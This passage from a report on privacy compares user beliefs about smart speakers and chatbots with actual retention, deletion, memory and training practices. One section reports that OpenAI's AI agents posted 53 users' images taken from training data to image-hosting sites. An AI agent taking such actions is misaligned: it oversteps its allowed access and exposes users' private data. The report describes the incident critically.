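The owners in Malkin and colleagues' study mostly erred by expecting too little storage. Al-Ameen, Chauhan and colleagues (2021), in *A Look into User's Privacy Perceptions and Data Practices of IoT Devices*, found errors in both directions. They brought 42 people in Logan, Utah, into a lab and showed each one descriptions of four connected devices from a list of 28. Participants said what information they thought each device collected and shared, and how long the company stored it. The researchers compared these answers with the devices' privacy policies.

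On whether the company stored information forever, the comparisons came out as follows:

| Type of device | Expected permanent storage, policy agreed | Expected permanent storage, policy did not | Did not expect it, policy did | Did not expect it, policy agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home | 0% | 58.3% | 0% | 41.7% |
| Entertainment | 9.5% | 47.6% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Pets | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |
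| Health and exercise | 60.0% | 0% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Toys and games | 16.7% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |

For smart-home devices, people wrongly expected permanent storage in 58.33% of the comparisons. In 83.33% of the comparisons for toys, the policy allowed permanent storage and people had not expected it.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Al-Ameen and colleagues do not say how many comparisons they are based on, but six people judged each device, and 58.33% is seven twelfths. The smart-home figure could come from as few as 12 judgements of two devices, and at most from 48 judgements of all eight. The toy figure is five sixths, so it could come from a single product.

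The participants also judged the devices from a description. Someone who has owned a smart speaker for a year may have come across its log of recordings, while a person reading about a coffee maker in a lab can rely only on general ideas about companies. Most of the 42 participants were students, 35 were under 35, and none had a background in cybersecurity.

Another problem, which Al-Ameen and colleagues acknowledge, is that they treated privacy policies as the truth when judging users' beliefs. They did not classify the policy as permanent storage in any of their smart-home comparisons. But their list of devices included Amazon's Echo Dot, and Malkin and colleagues had described indefinite storage as the standard practice for Echo recordings in 2019. Al-Ameen and colleagues may have left the Echo Dot out of the comparison, or they may have read its policy as meaning something short of permanent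 storage. If they read it that way, some of the people they marked as wrong were right about the recordings.

Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if participants assumed, like five people interviewed in Tabassum and colleagues' study, that large companies keep data because they can. 80% of participants thought that entertainment devices, which included products from Apple, Google and Sony, stored information forever. More than a third thought that the makers of pet devices, mostly small companies, kept information for less than six months. But the devices also differ in what they do, so company size may not be the reason.

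People's excessive suspicion extended beyond storage, but they could still miss data that a company did collect. In about 40% of comparisons for smart-home devices, people expected the company to collect financial information that its policy did not mention. In half, they thought a device sent data unencrypted when, according to its policy, the data was encrypted. But in 30%, they did not expect the company to collect information about how they used the device, which is nearly all a lamp can collect.

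People who overestimate what a smart speaker stores are harmed differently from people who underestimate it. They may say less to the speaker than they would like, or not buy one. They may also conclude that deletion is pointless and never look for a setting that would work. In Tabassum and colleagues' study, 15 of 23 participants thought the only way to stop a company sharing their data was to stop using the product.

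### What owners would accept

For each recording they heard, Malkin and colleagues' participants rated how acceptable it would be for the company to keep it for various periods. Keeping it for a week was acceptable for 90.8% of recordings, and keeping it for a year for 57.7%. Permanent storage was unacceptable for 47.4%. (The paper's introduction puts this at over half, but the lower figure is the one in its results.)

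People were not usually embarrassed by what they heard. Most requests were for things like music, timers and the weather, and 55.2% of participants would not have deleted any of the recordings they were played, while 13.8% would have deleted all of them. Some felt differently when the voice was not their own. One participant was "kind of shocked" to hear a son's voice, and of those who wanted to delete something, 13.5% gave a child's voice as a reason.

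When asked how long the company should keep recordings in general, about a quarter of participants were fine with it keeping them until they deleted them themselves, and 9.5% would leave the decision to the company. Nearly two-thirds wanted a fixed limit, and the median was 28 days. Almost half of all participants wanted less than three months, which was the shortest period Google offered when it introduced automatic deletion later that year. Amazon's shortest limit for saved recordings is now also three months.

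Malkin and colleagues asked participants how they would feel if a computer program or an employee analysed a recording for quality control. Participants found the program unacceptable for 15.3% of recordings and the employee for 31.3%. Amazon's workers were already listening to some recordings, but the public did not know this, so participants were answering what seemed to them a hypothetical question. One participant had guessed that nobody at Amazon listened live, but did not know whether anyone reviewed the recordings later. Amazon added an opt-out from human review later that year.

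Participants objected more to advertising than to human review. They objected to the vendor's own promotional offers for 48.7% of recordings, and to other companies' offers for 64.6%. Two speaker owners in Lau and colleagues' study said in 2017 that they had not seen adverts based on what they said to their speakers, though Amazon now says such adverts can appear.

Stated intentions are weaker evidence than past behavior. In Malkin and colleagues' survey, 77.8% said they would probably switch on automatic deletion if their assistant offered it, but only nine of the 116 respondents had ever deleted a recording by hand. These figures are compatible, because switching on a setting once is much easier than going through thousands of recordings. But Malkin and colleagues doubted that the new deletion settings would have much effect unless companies turned them on by default, because people tend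 to keep the settings they are given.

### How far the data travels

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy across the boundary*, asked 412 people in China, some of whom did not yet use a home assistant, to rate the privacy risk of different kinds of data on a scale from 1 to 7, depending on how far the data travelled and who received it. On average, data that stayed on the device scored 4.59, data that moved only within the home scored 4.55, and data that went out over the internet scored 4.89. Similarly, data that the assistant's provider received scored 4.66, while data that went on to other companies scored 4.85.

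The increases are statistically significant but small, about a third of a point when data leaves the home and a fifth of a point when it passes from the provider to another company. Even data that never left the device scored above the middle of the scale. In interviews with 40 of the participants, people described the distinction much more strongly than the scores suggest. One compared sharing with other companies to "dripping ink into water". Telling people that the data was encrypted lowered the perceived risk of sending it over the internet to about the same level as keeping it at home.

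Zhang and colleagues measured how people react to being told where their data goes, not where they think it goes. Participants rated data as riskier when they read that it would leave the home. Most of Tabassum and colleagues' participants with the service-oriented model did not draw data leaving the home until an interviewer asked, and nobody asks users about this in daily use.

Zhang and colleagues also found that people who were more aware of data collection saw more risk in it. This appears to conflict with the 2019 interviews, in which people with the advanced model were not much more worried than the others. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues asked whether people knew that an assistant collects a particular kind of data, while Tabassum and colleagues compared people by how well they understood the network. The correlation does not show that awareness causes concern,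 since people who worry about their data may also pay more attention to it. But one interviewee said they had seen no risk in an assistant looking at past orders because they had never considered that it might.

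## Where does a chatbot conversation go after it is sent?

Suppose the woman with the rash describes it to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, from a free personal account, and attaches a photo of her arm. Her request about the lamp could pass through three companies, while this message mostly stays with OpenAI. But OpenAI can make several copies of it for different purposes, with different rules for keeping and deleting them.

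### From the phone to the reply

The app encrypts the message before sending it, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it to answer. OpenAI stores the content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere.

The servers assemble the model's input, which includes OpenAI's instructions, the conversation so far and her new message. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses its parameters to calculate the probability of each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

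The model's parameters don't change as it replies, so afterward it has no record of the rash. If she then asks whether to put cream on it, the servers have to supply the earlier messages again so that the model can connect "it" with her arm. The chatbot service therefore has to keep a conversation for as long as the user might continue it, but keeping it longer serves other purposes.

### The log, the photo and the memory feature

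OpenAI says in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* that it keeps saved chats until the user deletes them. A deleted chat disappears from the user's account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI makes exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for chats it has already de-identified (stripped of details that link them to a person) and separated from the account.

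A photo uploaded to ChatGPT may need to be deleted separately from the chat. ChatGPT can save uploaded files in an area called Library, where they remain after the chat is deleted. Similarly, deleting Alexa recordings doesn't delete a smart lamp's history.

ChatGPT's memory feature may also save a fact from the conversation, such as her sensitive skin. If she asks about sunscreen a month later, the servers can add that fact to the text they give the model. The fact is a note in her account, and it no longer affects the replies once the servers stop supplying it.

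*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of six developers' privacy policies, reports that most large US chatbots had a memory feature by May 2025. OpenAI's was on by default. ChatGPT could also use memories when it searched the web through another company's search engine, so a saved fact might influence a query sent outside OpenAI.

Memory and training have separate settings, as OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains. Someone who switches memory off to stop the company learning from her chats has left training on. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats or create memories from them, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A personalised temporary chat can still draw on memories that ChatGPT saved earlier.

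### Safety checks and human review

Providers also run automated checks for misuse. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is unusually specific about what happens to conversations that its systems flag as breaking its rules. According to its *How long do you store my data?*, it may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a study of five chatbots, explains that the scores show why the system flagged a conversation but don't contain the conversation itself. Keeping them lets the company see whether a check flags more or fewer chats over time.

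A person may read her message too. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and outside contractors to see chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters and improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason.

Christakis found that all five providers reserved the right to have people read conversations, but users usually had no way to discover whether anyone had read theirs. Google gave the plainest warning, telling users of its Gemini chatbot not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before reviewers read them, and Anthropic does something similar, but this helps less if the user has mentioned her name, employer or town in the chat. King and colleagues note that contractors who reviewed Meta's chatbot conversations told reporters they routinely saw identifying information,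 and that the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

### Advertising

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 11 August, it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adverts appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan. OpenAI says the advertising revenue helps pay for the computing these plans need.

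The company chooses an advert by matching it to the current conversation. If personalisation is on, which Christakis found to be the default, it may also use past chats and memories. In *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that advertisers never see conversations and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI can keep that promise and still use her chats to choose the adverts she sees, because it does the matching itself.

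OpenAI doesn't place adverts near conversations about health, so she shouldn't see one under the reply about her rash. It doesn't say there whether that chat could affect which advert appears beside a later chat about holiday packing. She can turn off personalisation, or clear the data used for adverts, which OpenAI then removes within 30 days. Clearing it doesn't delete any chats. Free users can also switch adverts off in exchange for fewer messages and features.

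### Selection for training

If training is on, OpenAI may add her conversation to the data for a future model. It doesn't tell users which chats it has selected. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it first takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in the data.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well companies remove personal information from chats. King and colleagues found that only Microsoft listed what it removed, including names, phone numbers and addresses. Microsoft also said it blurred faces in images. Other companies may do the same without listing it. Jennifer King, who led the study, told ABC News in *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that there was "very little transparency" about how companies clean the data.

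Even a thoroughly cleaned message can identify its sender. If it describes a rash that began after a particular accident at a particular factory, a colleague might recognise the sender without seeing her name.

### Why deleting the chat doesn't undo training

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the text in the training data. Write θ for all the parameters together and *x* for her conversation. The software first calculates a loss, which is large when the model finds the text improbable:

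L(θ, *x*) = −log p(*x* | θ)

Here p(*x* | θ) is the probability that the model gives to the text. The software then works out the gradient, written ∇L, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (average of ∇L over a batch of texts)

The number η sets the size of the step. If the batch contains 1,000 texts, her conversation contributes a thousandth of the average. Companies also change the parameters in other ways, such as rewarding the replies that people prefer.

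Deleting the stored text doesn't change the parameters, and the conversation doesn't appear in θ(new) as a passage that somebody could find and erase. Nobody can simply subtract her share of the step later, because each later step started from parameters that her conversation had already changed.

An average is a much simpler example of the same thing. A clinic has ten patients, nine aged 40 and one aged 50, and reports an average age of 41. If it shreds the older patient's form, the reported average is still 41, although the average of the other nine is 40. The clinic can recalculate the average from the remaining forms in a few seconds. The equivalent for a chatbot is to train it again without the deleted conversation, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Researchers who study unlearning are looking for less expensive ways to get close to that result.

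A single conversation usually leaves a trace in a model that is far too faint for anyone to read. But models memorise some of their training text. Christakis describes an experiment in which researchers at Stanford and Yale asked commercial models to continue passages from well-known novels. Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%.

Those figures are probably a poor guide to the risk to a chat, because copies and quotations of a famous novel appear all over the internet, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. The researchers also knew how the book began, whereas a stranger trying to extract the woman's conversation about her rash wouldn't know her opening words. Christakis found few public cases of a mainstream chatbot revealing someone's private chat in this way. When Google tested its Gemini 2 models, it found no personal information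 in the output it classified as memorised. The risk to the woman's message is therefore likely to be very small. It would be larger for a distinctive text that many people had pasted into chatbots.

A user can delete a saved memory, which affects only her own conversations, but she has no way to reverse training, which changes the model that everyone uses.

### The same message, with training on and off

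Suppose she deletes the chat the same evening, she gives no feedback on the reply, nothing triggers a safety check, and no court has ordered OpenAI to keep the chat. The table follows OpenAI's help pages as they stood in November and December 2026.

| Time since she sent it | Training left on | Training switched off beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| One day | The chat has gone from her screen, but OpenAI still has it. OpenAI may also have a de-identified copy for training | The chat has gone from her screen, but OpenAI still has it |
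| One month | OpenAI should have deleted the chat. Any de-identified copy can remain | OpenAI should have deleted the chat |
| Two years | Any de-identified copy may still exist, and models trained on it still carry its influence | Nothing should remain |

If OpenAI hadn't made a de-identified copy by the time she deleted the chat, the two columns would be the same. She can't check this, because OpenAI doesn't say in its help pages how soon it makes these copies or how long it keeps them. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, reproduces the clause in OpenAI's privacy policy that exempts de-identified copies from deletion. Deleting a chat promptly protects her better than deleting it a year later, but OpenAI may already have made a copy.

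Most people probably don't delete their chats. In both columns, OpenAI would still have the full conversation after two years if she kept this one. The same is true of the photo if she deleted the chat but forgot to delete the photo from Library.

She could also switch training off after sending the message. OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations once a user has opted out, so this may not protect the chat about the rash. When a Claude user turns the setting off, Anthropic also stops using her earlier chats for future training, and it leaves out any chat she has deleted. Neither step affects models that Anthropic has already trained or training runs in progress.

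Two years later, the difference in her case would depend mostly on whether Anthropic had used the chat for training while the setting was on. The setting would matter less if Anthropic's safety systems had flagged the conversation. Anthropic could then have kept the text for about those two years, and could keep the scores for another five.

### How the providers compare

For ChatGPT and Claude, the companies' own pages from the second half of 2026 give most of the details:

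| Practice | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on personal accounts | On by default. Users can turn it off and keep their history | On by default, according to Christakis. Users can turn it off and keep their history |
| Chats the user keeps | OpenAI keeps them until she deletes them | Anthropic states no end date. With training on, it may keep de-identified data for up to five years |
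| Chats the user deletes | OpenAI removes them within 30 days, except for de-identified copies and security or legal needs | Anthropic removes them within 30 days, except for legal needs, disputes and rule violations |
| Human review | For abuse and security, support, legal matters and model improvement | For safety, security incidents and, depending on settings and feedback, model improvement, according to Christakis |
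| Clicking thumbs up or down | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Anthropic keeps the related data for five years |
| Business accounts | OpenAI doesn't train on them by default | Anthropic deletes messages sent through its interface for developers within 30 days, with exceptions |

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* is the source for the last entry. Business accounts also have an advantage with most other providers, because companies typically exclude business customers' chats from training, as King and colleagues found.

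The next table relies on the two policy studies, so its entries are older. The Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek entries are from February 2026, except for Gemini's 18-month limit, which is from May 2025. The other three rows are also from May 2025.

| Chatbot | Default training use | How long the company keeps chats | Human review | Feedback click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | On while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | 18 months unless the user changes it. Up to 72 hours if the setting is off | Yes. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes hers | Can allow Google to use the chat when the setting is off |
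| Grok (xAI) | On, with an opt-out | About 30 days after deletion, with exceptions | Yes, by authorised staff | Overrides the opt-out for that chat |
| DeepSeek | The policy allows it. How to opt out is unclear | No clear period for reviewed chats | The policy allows staff access when necessary | Unclear |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | On, with an opt-out | Not indefinitely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta AI | On, with no clear opt-out | As long as Meta says it needs them | Yes, according to news reports | Unclear |
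| Nova (Amazon) | On, judging by a notice in the chatbot | Indefinitely | The notice allows it | Unclear |

King and colleagues read 28 documents, including privacy policies, linked notices and help pages. OpenAI described its practices across six of them. Their main conclusion was that all six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. This is least certain for Amazon, because its privacy policy didn't mention training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in Nova saying that Amazon might review and keep interactions to develop its services, including AI models.

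Christakis also looked at settings and messages in the chatbots themselves, which helps explain an inconsistency in the earlier study. King and colleagues write that Google gave no clear way to opt out, but they list one in their table. Christakis found that a Gemini user could stop Google from training on her future chats by turning off Keep Activity, but she would then lose the history that let her return to them. If the woman wanted to keep her conversation about the rash to show a doctor, she would have to leave the setting on and accept that Google might train on it.

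Both studies also describe Anthropic as keeping chats for 30 days if the user declines training. On Anthropic's page, as of July 2026, the 30 days apply to chats that the user has deleted. A Claude user who turns training off but doesn't delete her chats shouldn't expect them to be deleted after a month. Since two careful studies gave a different impression, ordinary users could easily get this wrong too.

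An opt-out may not cover everything, even when the user finds it. OpenAI has separate controls for voice mode and for some of the data in Codex, its coding tool. It may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even when the main setting is off. These exceptions wouldn't affect a typed message about a rash, but a user who clicks thumbs up because the advice helped may release the whole conversation for training despite the opt-out.

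Neither study could examine what the companies do behind their policies. Christakis acknowledges this explicitly, and treats unclear wording as a finding in itself because users can't make a sound decision without knowing the rules. The policies can also change within months. Anthropic didn't train on ordinary consumer chats until autumn 2025. It asked existing users to choose a setting by 8 October, and after that date they had to choose before they could continue using Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

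### Why the companies keep and train on chats

OpenAI says that training on conversations makes its models more accurate, more capable, safer and better at solving users' problems. Companies also have a commercial reason to train on customers' chats, which King and colleagues describe as a valuable source of new material because developers have already collected much of the text on the public internet.

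OpenAI's reasons for training on consumer chats would apply equally to business chats, which it excludes from training by default. The difference probably reflects what business customers will accept, since they can negotiate contracts or switch to another provider.

Companies mostly cite security, abuse and legal duties as reasons for keeping chats. These are real needs. A company can't investigate an attack if the attacker can erase the evidence. But some of the explanations are too broad to help a user predict anything. Meta, for example, said it kept information for as long as it needed to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own or others' interests.

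### When a court stops deletion

The legal exception became important in May 2025, when Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve chat data that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the newspaper and other publishers argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

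The order covered ChatGPT's free and paid personal plans, the Team plan for small businesses, and many customers of OpenAI's interface for developers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. A user on an affected plan who deleted a chat that June would have seen it disappear as usual, but OpenAI kept a copy beyond the normal 30 days.

OpenAI told customers that the order didn't change its training policies, so preserving a chat for the lawsuit didn't make it training data. The copy could still matter to a user who had deleted a chat to keep it from other people, because it was kept for possible use in court.

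The general requirement ended on 26 September 2025. From that date, OpenAI could resume deleting new chats on its normal schedule, but it still had to keep the data it had already preserved and continue preserving chats from some accounts the publishers had identified. The judge confirmed the end of the general requirement in an order the following month.

Because of this, the entry "OpenAI should have deleted the chat" in the table of what remains after one month would have been wrong for about four months of 2025. A user who read the policy carefully could have known that a legal exception existed, but not that a court would apply it to millions of people who had nothing to do with the case.

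### Copies that got out

Some chats have reached the public because users shared them. OpenAI let search engines list some conversations that users had shared by link, but withdrew the feature after complaints. King and colleagues found that Amazon also made shared Nova chats available to search engines, with users' names removed. In both cases users had created the links themselves, though they may have meant only a friend to see them.

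The images that OpenAI reported on 25 September 2026 were different, because users had shared them only with ChatGPT. The company's AI agents, models that can take actions such as visiting websites, had posted 53 user images to image-hosting sites. This was the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data, according to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI expected its wider investigation of its agents to take months, so it may find more images.

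*OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the agents apparently got the images from OpenAI's training data, where the company stored them in anonymised form. The agents posted the images as unlisted links, which people can open if they have the address but can't find by browsing the site. OpenAI had most of the images removed and was working on the rest. It didn't say which sites they were posted on or whether they showed real people.

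The incident shows that training carries a risk besides memorisation, though fifty-three is a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Before a company can train on an image, it has to store a copy where its training systems can reach it, and other people or systems may be able to reach that copy too. Removing the account name from a photo of a rash also leaves any tattoo beside it, which could identify the person.

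Mills reports that all 53 images came from users who had not opted out of training. If the woman had switched training off before she attached the photo, and hadn't clicked a feedback button, the photo shouldn't have been in the data that the agents reached. Deleting the chat afterwards would have helped only if OpenAI hadn't already made its de-identified copy.

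## What do chatbot users believe about storage, deletion and training?

The 53 images that OpenAI's agents posted online all came from users who had not opted out of training. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 chatbot users in the UK for *Hoovered up as a data point*, and only 15 of them (7.1%) said they had opted out. Many expected the opt-out and the delete buttons to do more than they can.

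### A survey about an invented chatbot

Malki and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use a chatbot at least once a month. The invitation didn't mention privacy, because that could have attracted people who were unusually worried about it. Nearly all the participants had used ChatGPT, and about 70% had a university degree.

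The survey showed participants pictures of ConvoGenie, a chatbot the researchers had made up after examining ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Its settings page had a switch labelled "Chat history and training" and buttons for deleting all chats and deleting the account. Participants said what they expected to happen if they used each control.

The study used an invented chatbot, ConvoGenie, so people who used different products could all answer the same questions, and their opinions of OpenAI or Google were less likely to influence the answers. This matters because the smart-home interviews found that people often judge data practices by a company's reputation. But nobody had ever used ConvoGenie, so the answers show what people infer from a settings page, which may differ from what they believe about their own chatbot. ConvoGenie also has no real data practices, so the researchers had to judge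 the answers by what real providers do, mainly OpenAI.

Some people in a pilot did not know what model training was, so the final survey began with a short definition. All 211 participants had read an explanation that ordinary users don't get when they open a settings page, so the results probably overstate what users know.

### Does opting out undo earlier training?

The survey offered three answers about what would happen after switching off "Chat history and training":

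| Expected result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| No training on my data in future, but the model keeps what it has already learned from it | 54.0% |
| No training on my data in future, and the model loses what it has already learned from it | 36.0% |
| The company goes on training on my data | 10.0% |

The first answer is correct, because switching off the setting doesn't change a model that the company has already trained.

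Some people must have guessed the correct answer. But only 21 people chose the last answer, so there can't have been many more than 21 random guessers among those who chose each of the others. That leaves at least 93 people (44%) who knew the right answer and at least 55 (26%) who expected the setting to work backwards, which is most of the people who chose that answer.

The label on the switch may partly explain this mistake. Someone who switches off "Chat history" could reasonably expect the history to disappear, and might assume that this includes whatever the model learned from it. At the time, ChatGPT also linked chat history to training, so users who turned off training lost their chat history too. ChatGPT now has separate controls, and a survey that copied the current page might find fewer people making the mistake.

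The answer counted as correct also gives the companies slightly too much credit, because OpenAI's promise covers only new conversations and makes an exception when a user clicks a feedback button. A participant who chose the third answer because she was thinking of last month's chats could have been right.

### What people expect the delete button to do

For deletion, Malki and colleagues asked when each of several things would happen, if ever. These are the answers for "Delete all chats", with the three longest periods added together:

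| Expected result | Immediately | Within days | Within weeks, months or years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can't see my chats any more | 90.0% | 5.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| The company has permanently deleted my chats | 76.4% | 11.8% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| The model has lost what it learned from my chats | 31.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 47.4% |

People gave similar answers about deleting their whole account.

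They were right that the chats would disappear from the screen at once. But 88.2% also expected the company to delete its copy within days, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves up to 30 days, with exceptions. The difference is unimportant for most people, but it would have mattered to a ChatGPT user who deleted a chat in June 2025, when a court order was stopping OpenAI from deleting it. Some participants may have read "permanently deleted" to mean only that they couldn't get the chats back, which would make their answer correct.

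The mistake about the model was at least as common here as in the question about opting out. Just over half (52.6%) expected the model to lose what it had learned from deleted chats at some point, most of them immediately or within days. The correct answer for a model that is already trained is "never". A few people who answered "within years" may have expected the company to replace the model eventually, which is reasonable if the company leaves the deleted chats out of the next one.

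In five of the six answer options for the deletion question, the model would lose what it had learned, so the difference between 52.6% and 36.0% doesn't show that people trust the delete button more than the opt-out. Blind guessing was probably rare, though, because few people chose "weeks", "months" or "years", which random guessers would have chosen as often as "immediately".

Malki and colleagues compare the mistake to a simple "press delete and it's gone" picture of how computers work. The mistake can also affect when people act. If the woman with the rash believes that deleting her chat will remove it from the model, she has no reason to look for the training setting before she sends the message. Deletion was the most common protective step in the survey, and 31.3% of participants had deleted chats. Some of them may have mistakenly thought that deletion would undo training.

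### Knowing about the opt-out without using it

Most participants hadn't known that they could opt out of training. Only 61 of the 211 (28.9%) had, compared with about half who knew they could delete their chat history. But even among the 61, at least 46 had never used the opt-out. (The paper prints this number as 41, but that can't be right if only 15 people had opted out.)

Lack of concern is a likely reason. Malki and colleagues described ten scenarios, such as a data breach or a company selling insights about someone's health to advertisers, and asked participants how concerned they were about each one. Training concerned them least, with 73.9% not at all or only a little concerned and 9.0% quite or very concerned. More participants were quite or very concerned about information staying in a model after the user had deleted the original (30.4%) and about an attacker making the chatbot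 reveal other people's chats (42.1%).

These answers fit together poorly, because training is what puts information into the model. Malki and colleagues suspect that many people understand "training" as general product improvement, similar to how companies use statistics about which buttons people click. But someone who understands training may also choose to leave it on, because the chance that a model will reveal one ordinary message is very small, or because they are happy to help improve the product.

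Opting out could also mean losing one's chat history, as it still did for Gemini users in early 2026. Some people saw little point in trying. Fourteen participants expressed cynicism or distrust of the companies in their comments, and one wrote, "I assume I have no protections other than safety in numbers".

Newer studies give somewhat different figures, but none suggests that opting out is common. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 14% of the participants who were shown a training opt-out said they had used one in emotional conversations with a chatbot. Many of the others were confused about how training works. These responses came from an experiment on which controls make people more willing to use a chatbot, so the participants had been thinking about personal conversations.

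People say they would do more to manage their privacy than they have done. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, asked 267 US chatbot users how likely they were to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation, and 41% said likely or very likely. The question covered any privacy setting and asked about intentions. The 7.1% in the UK survey is based on what people reported having done, so it is probably the better guide to how many people change the training setting.

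Malki and colleagues also found that participants who used several chatbots had nearly 18 times the odds of having opted out, and those who used chatbots for work had more than seven times the odds. With only 15 people in the group, a few different answers could have changed these numbers a great deal, so the survey can't establish how large the differences are. People who try several chatbots plausibly see more settings pages, which could explain some of the difference.

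### Is a chatbot like a search engine?

Fixed-choice questions reveal little about why people expect what they do, so other researchers have used interviews. An early example is *It's a Fair Game* (2024), a study of people who used ChatGPT and similar chatbots. According to Malki and colleagues, many of them misunderstood how ChatGPT produces its replies, and some thought it worked like a search engine. This made it harder for them to see that a model could memorise what they typed. The interviewees also found training and memorisation too abstract to worry about.

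Someone who thinks a chatbot works like a search engine, finding pages that other people have written, would have no reason to expect their questions to be used to train it. They could still correctly expect the company to keep a record of their questions, as search companies do, while being wrong about training.

Some users still think chatbots look up their answers. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the United States who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Eight compared chatbots to search engines, saying they collected and rephrased information from the internet or matched keywords with websites. Another four thought the chatbot searched its own database. The comparison to search engines was partly true by then, since chatbots such as ChatGPT can search the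 web. Someone who had seen a reply with links to websites might reasonably think that all replies came from the web.

### Who is in the picture?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, studied which companies people think are involved when they use a chatbot. They asked 21 people in the United States to book a New York hotel with Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service, and with ChatGPT, which used an add-on from the travel company Expedia. Participants worked from a sheet of invented personal details and stopped just before submitting the booking. They then drew where they thought the information had gone and explained their drawings aloud.

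Wang and colleagues sorted the drawings into four mental models, according to the role people gave the chatbot:

| Model | How the person pictures the chatbot | Held for Gemini | Held for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | It collects the details itself and passes them to its parent company, which is separate | 4 people | 0 |
| Medium | It is a window through which the parent company receives the details and arranges the booking | 4 people | 0 |
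| Representation | It and the parent company are the same thing | 4 people | 0 |
| Agent | It sends the details straight to the booking service, and the parent company plays no part | 9 people | 21 people |

People's mental models affected how far they extended their trust in Google to Gemini. One participant with the key player model thought that Google had strict rules for personal information but that Gemini might not follow them. Those with the representation model saw Google and Gemini as inseparable. One of them wouldn't give Gemini payment details because of Google's record on privacy, while another was fairly relaxed about sharing them because she already knew Google.

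In their drawings, all 21 participants showed details going from the user to ChatGPT and on to Expedia. They all left out OpenAI, which keeps the conversation log, may have staff read it and may train on it. Five had privacy concerns about ChatGPT, while 20 had concerns about Gemini. Wang and colleagues think the Expedia logo gave people a familiar company to trust. Google's hotel service was harder to tell apart from the rest of Google, which many participants already associated with collecting data.

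The two chatbots also worked differently in the test, which could explain some of the contrast. Gemini appeared to complete the booking itself, whereas ChatGPT gave people a link to finish booking on Expedia's website. Booking a hotel also draws attention to the booking company. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a rash sees no other company's logo and might picture the data's route differently.

A person who leaves the company out of a drawing may still think it has a copy. In Tabassum and colleagues' smart-home interviews, most people with the simpler model didn't draw a company's server, but when asked, everyone said that some data was stored outside the home. Wang and colleagues studied who receives the data, and their four models don't include how long anyone keeps it or whether it is used for training. Still, a user who never thinks of OpenAI is unlikely to wonder how long it keeps their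 data.

### Memory mistaken for training

Memory features give users another reason to misunderstand training, because a chatbot that recalls a fact from last month seems to have learned it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory feature. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks up stored text and adds it to what the model reads, which is roughly what ChatGPT does with saved memories.

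Zhang, Ma and colleagues found four kinds of belief. Some participants thought memory lasted only as long as one conversation. Others thought the chatbot summarised what they said or picked out points to keep, and one imagined it putting these in a separate "memory", which is close to how ChatGPT's saved memories work. Another group said they didn't know how it worked, including one who did AI research but had never used the feature.

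The remaining group thought that memory was further training. One participant described the chatbot gathering new information and then "conducting further training" on top of the original data. Another asked whether memory involved relabelling past chats and putting them into the model. The paper calls this view prevalent but quotes only these two people, so it may have been less common than that suggests. All 18 participants were between 19 and 27, and most were students or recent graduates, so older users may have different beliefs.

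Someone who confuses memory with training may switch off memory and think she has opted out of training. Or she may make the opposite mistake and worry that a saved fact about her sensitive skin has become part of a model that answers everyone else. Saving the fact to memory doesn't train the model, but the chat it came from may have been used for training if she left training on.

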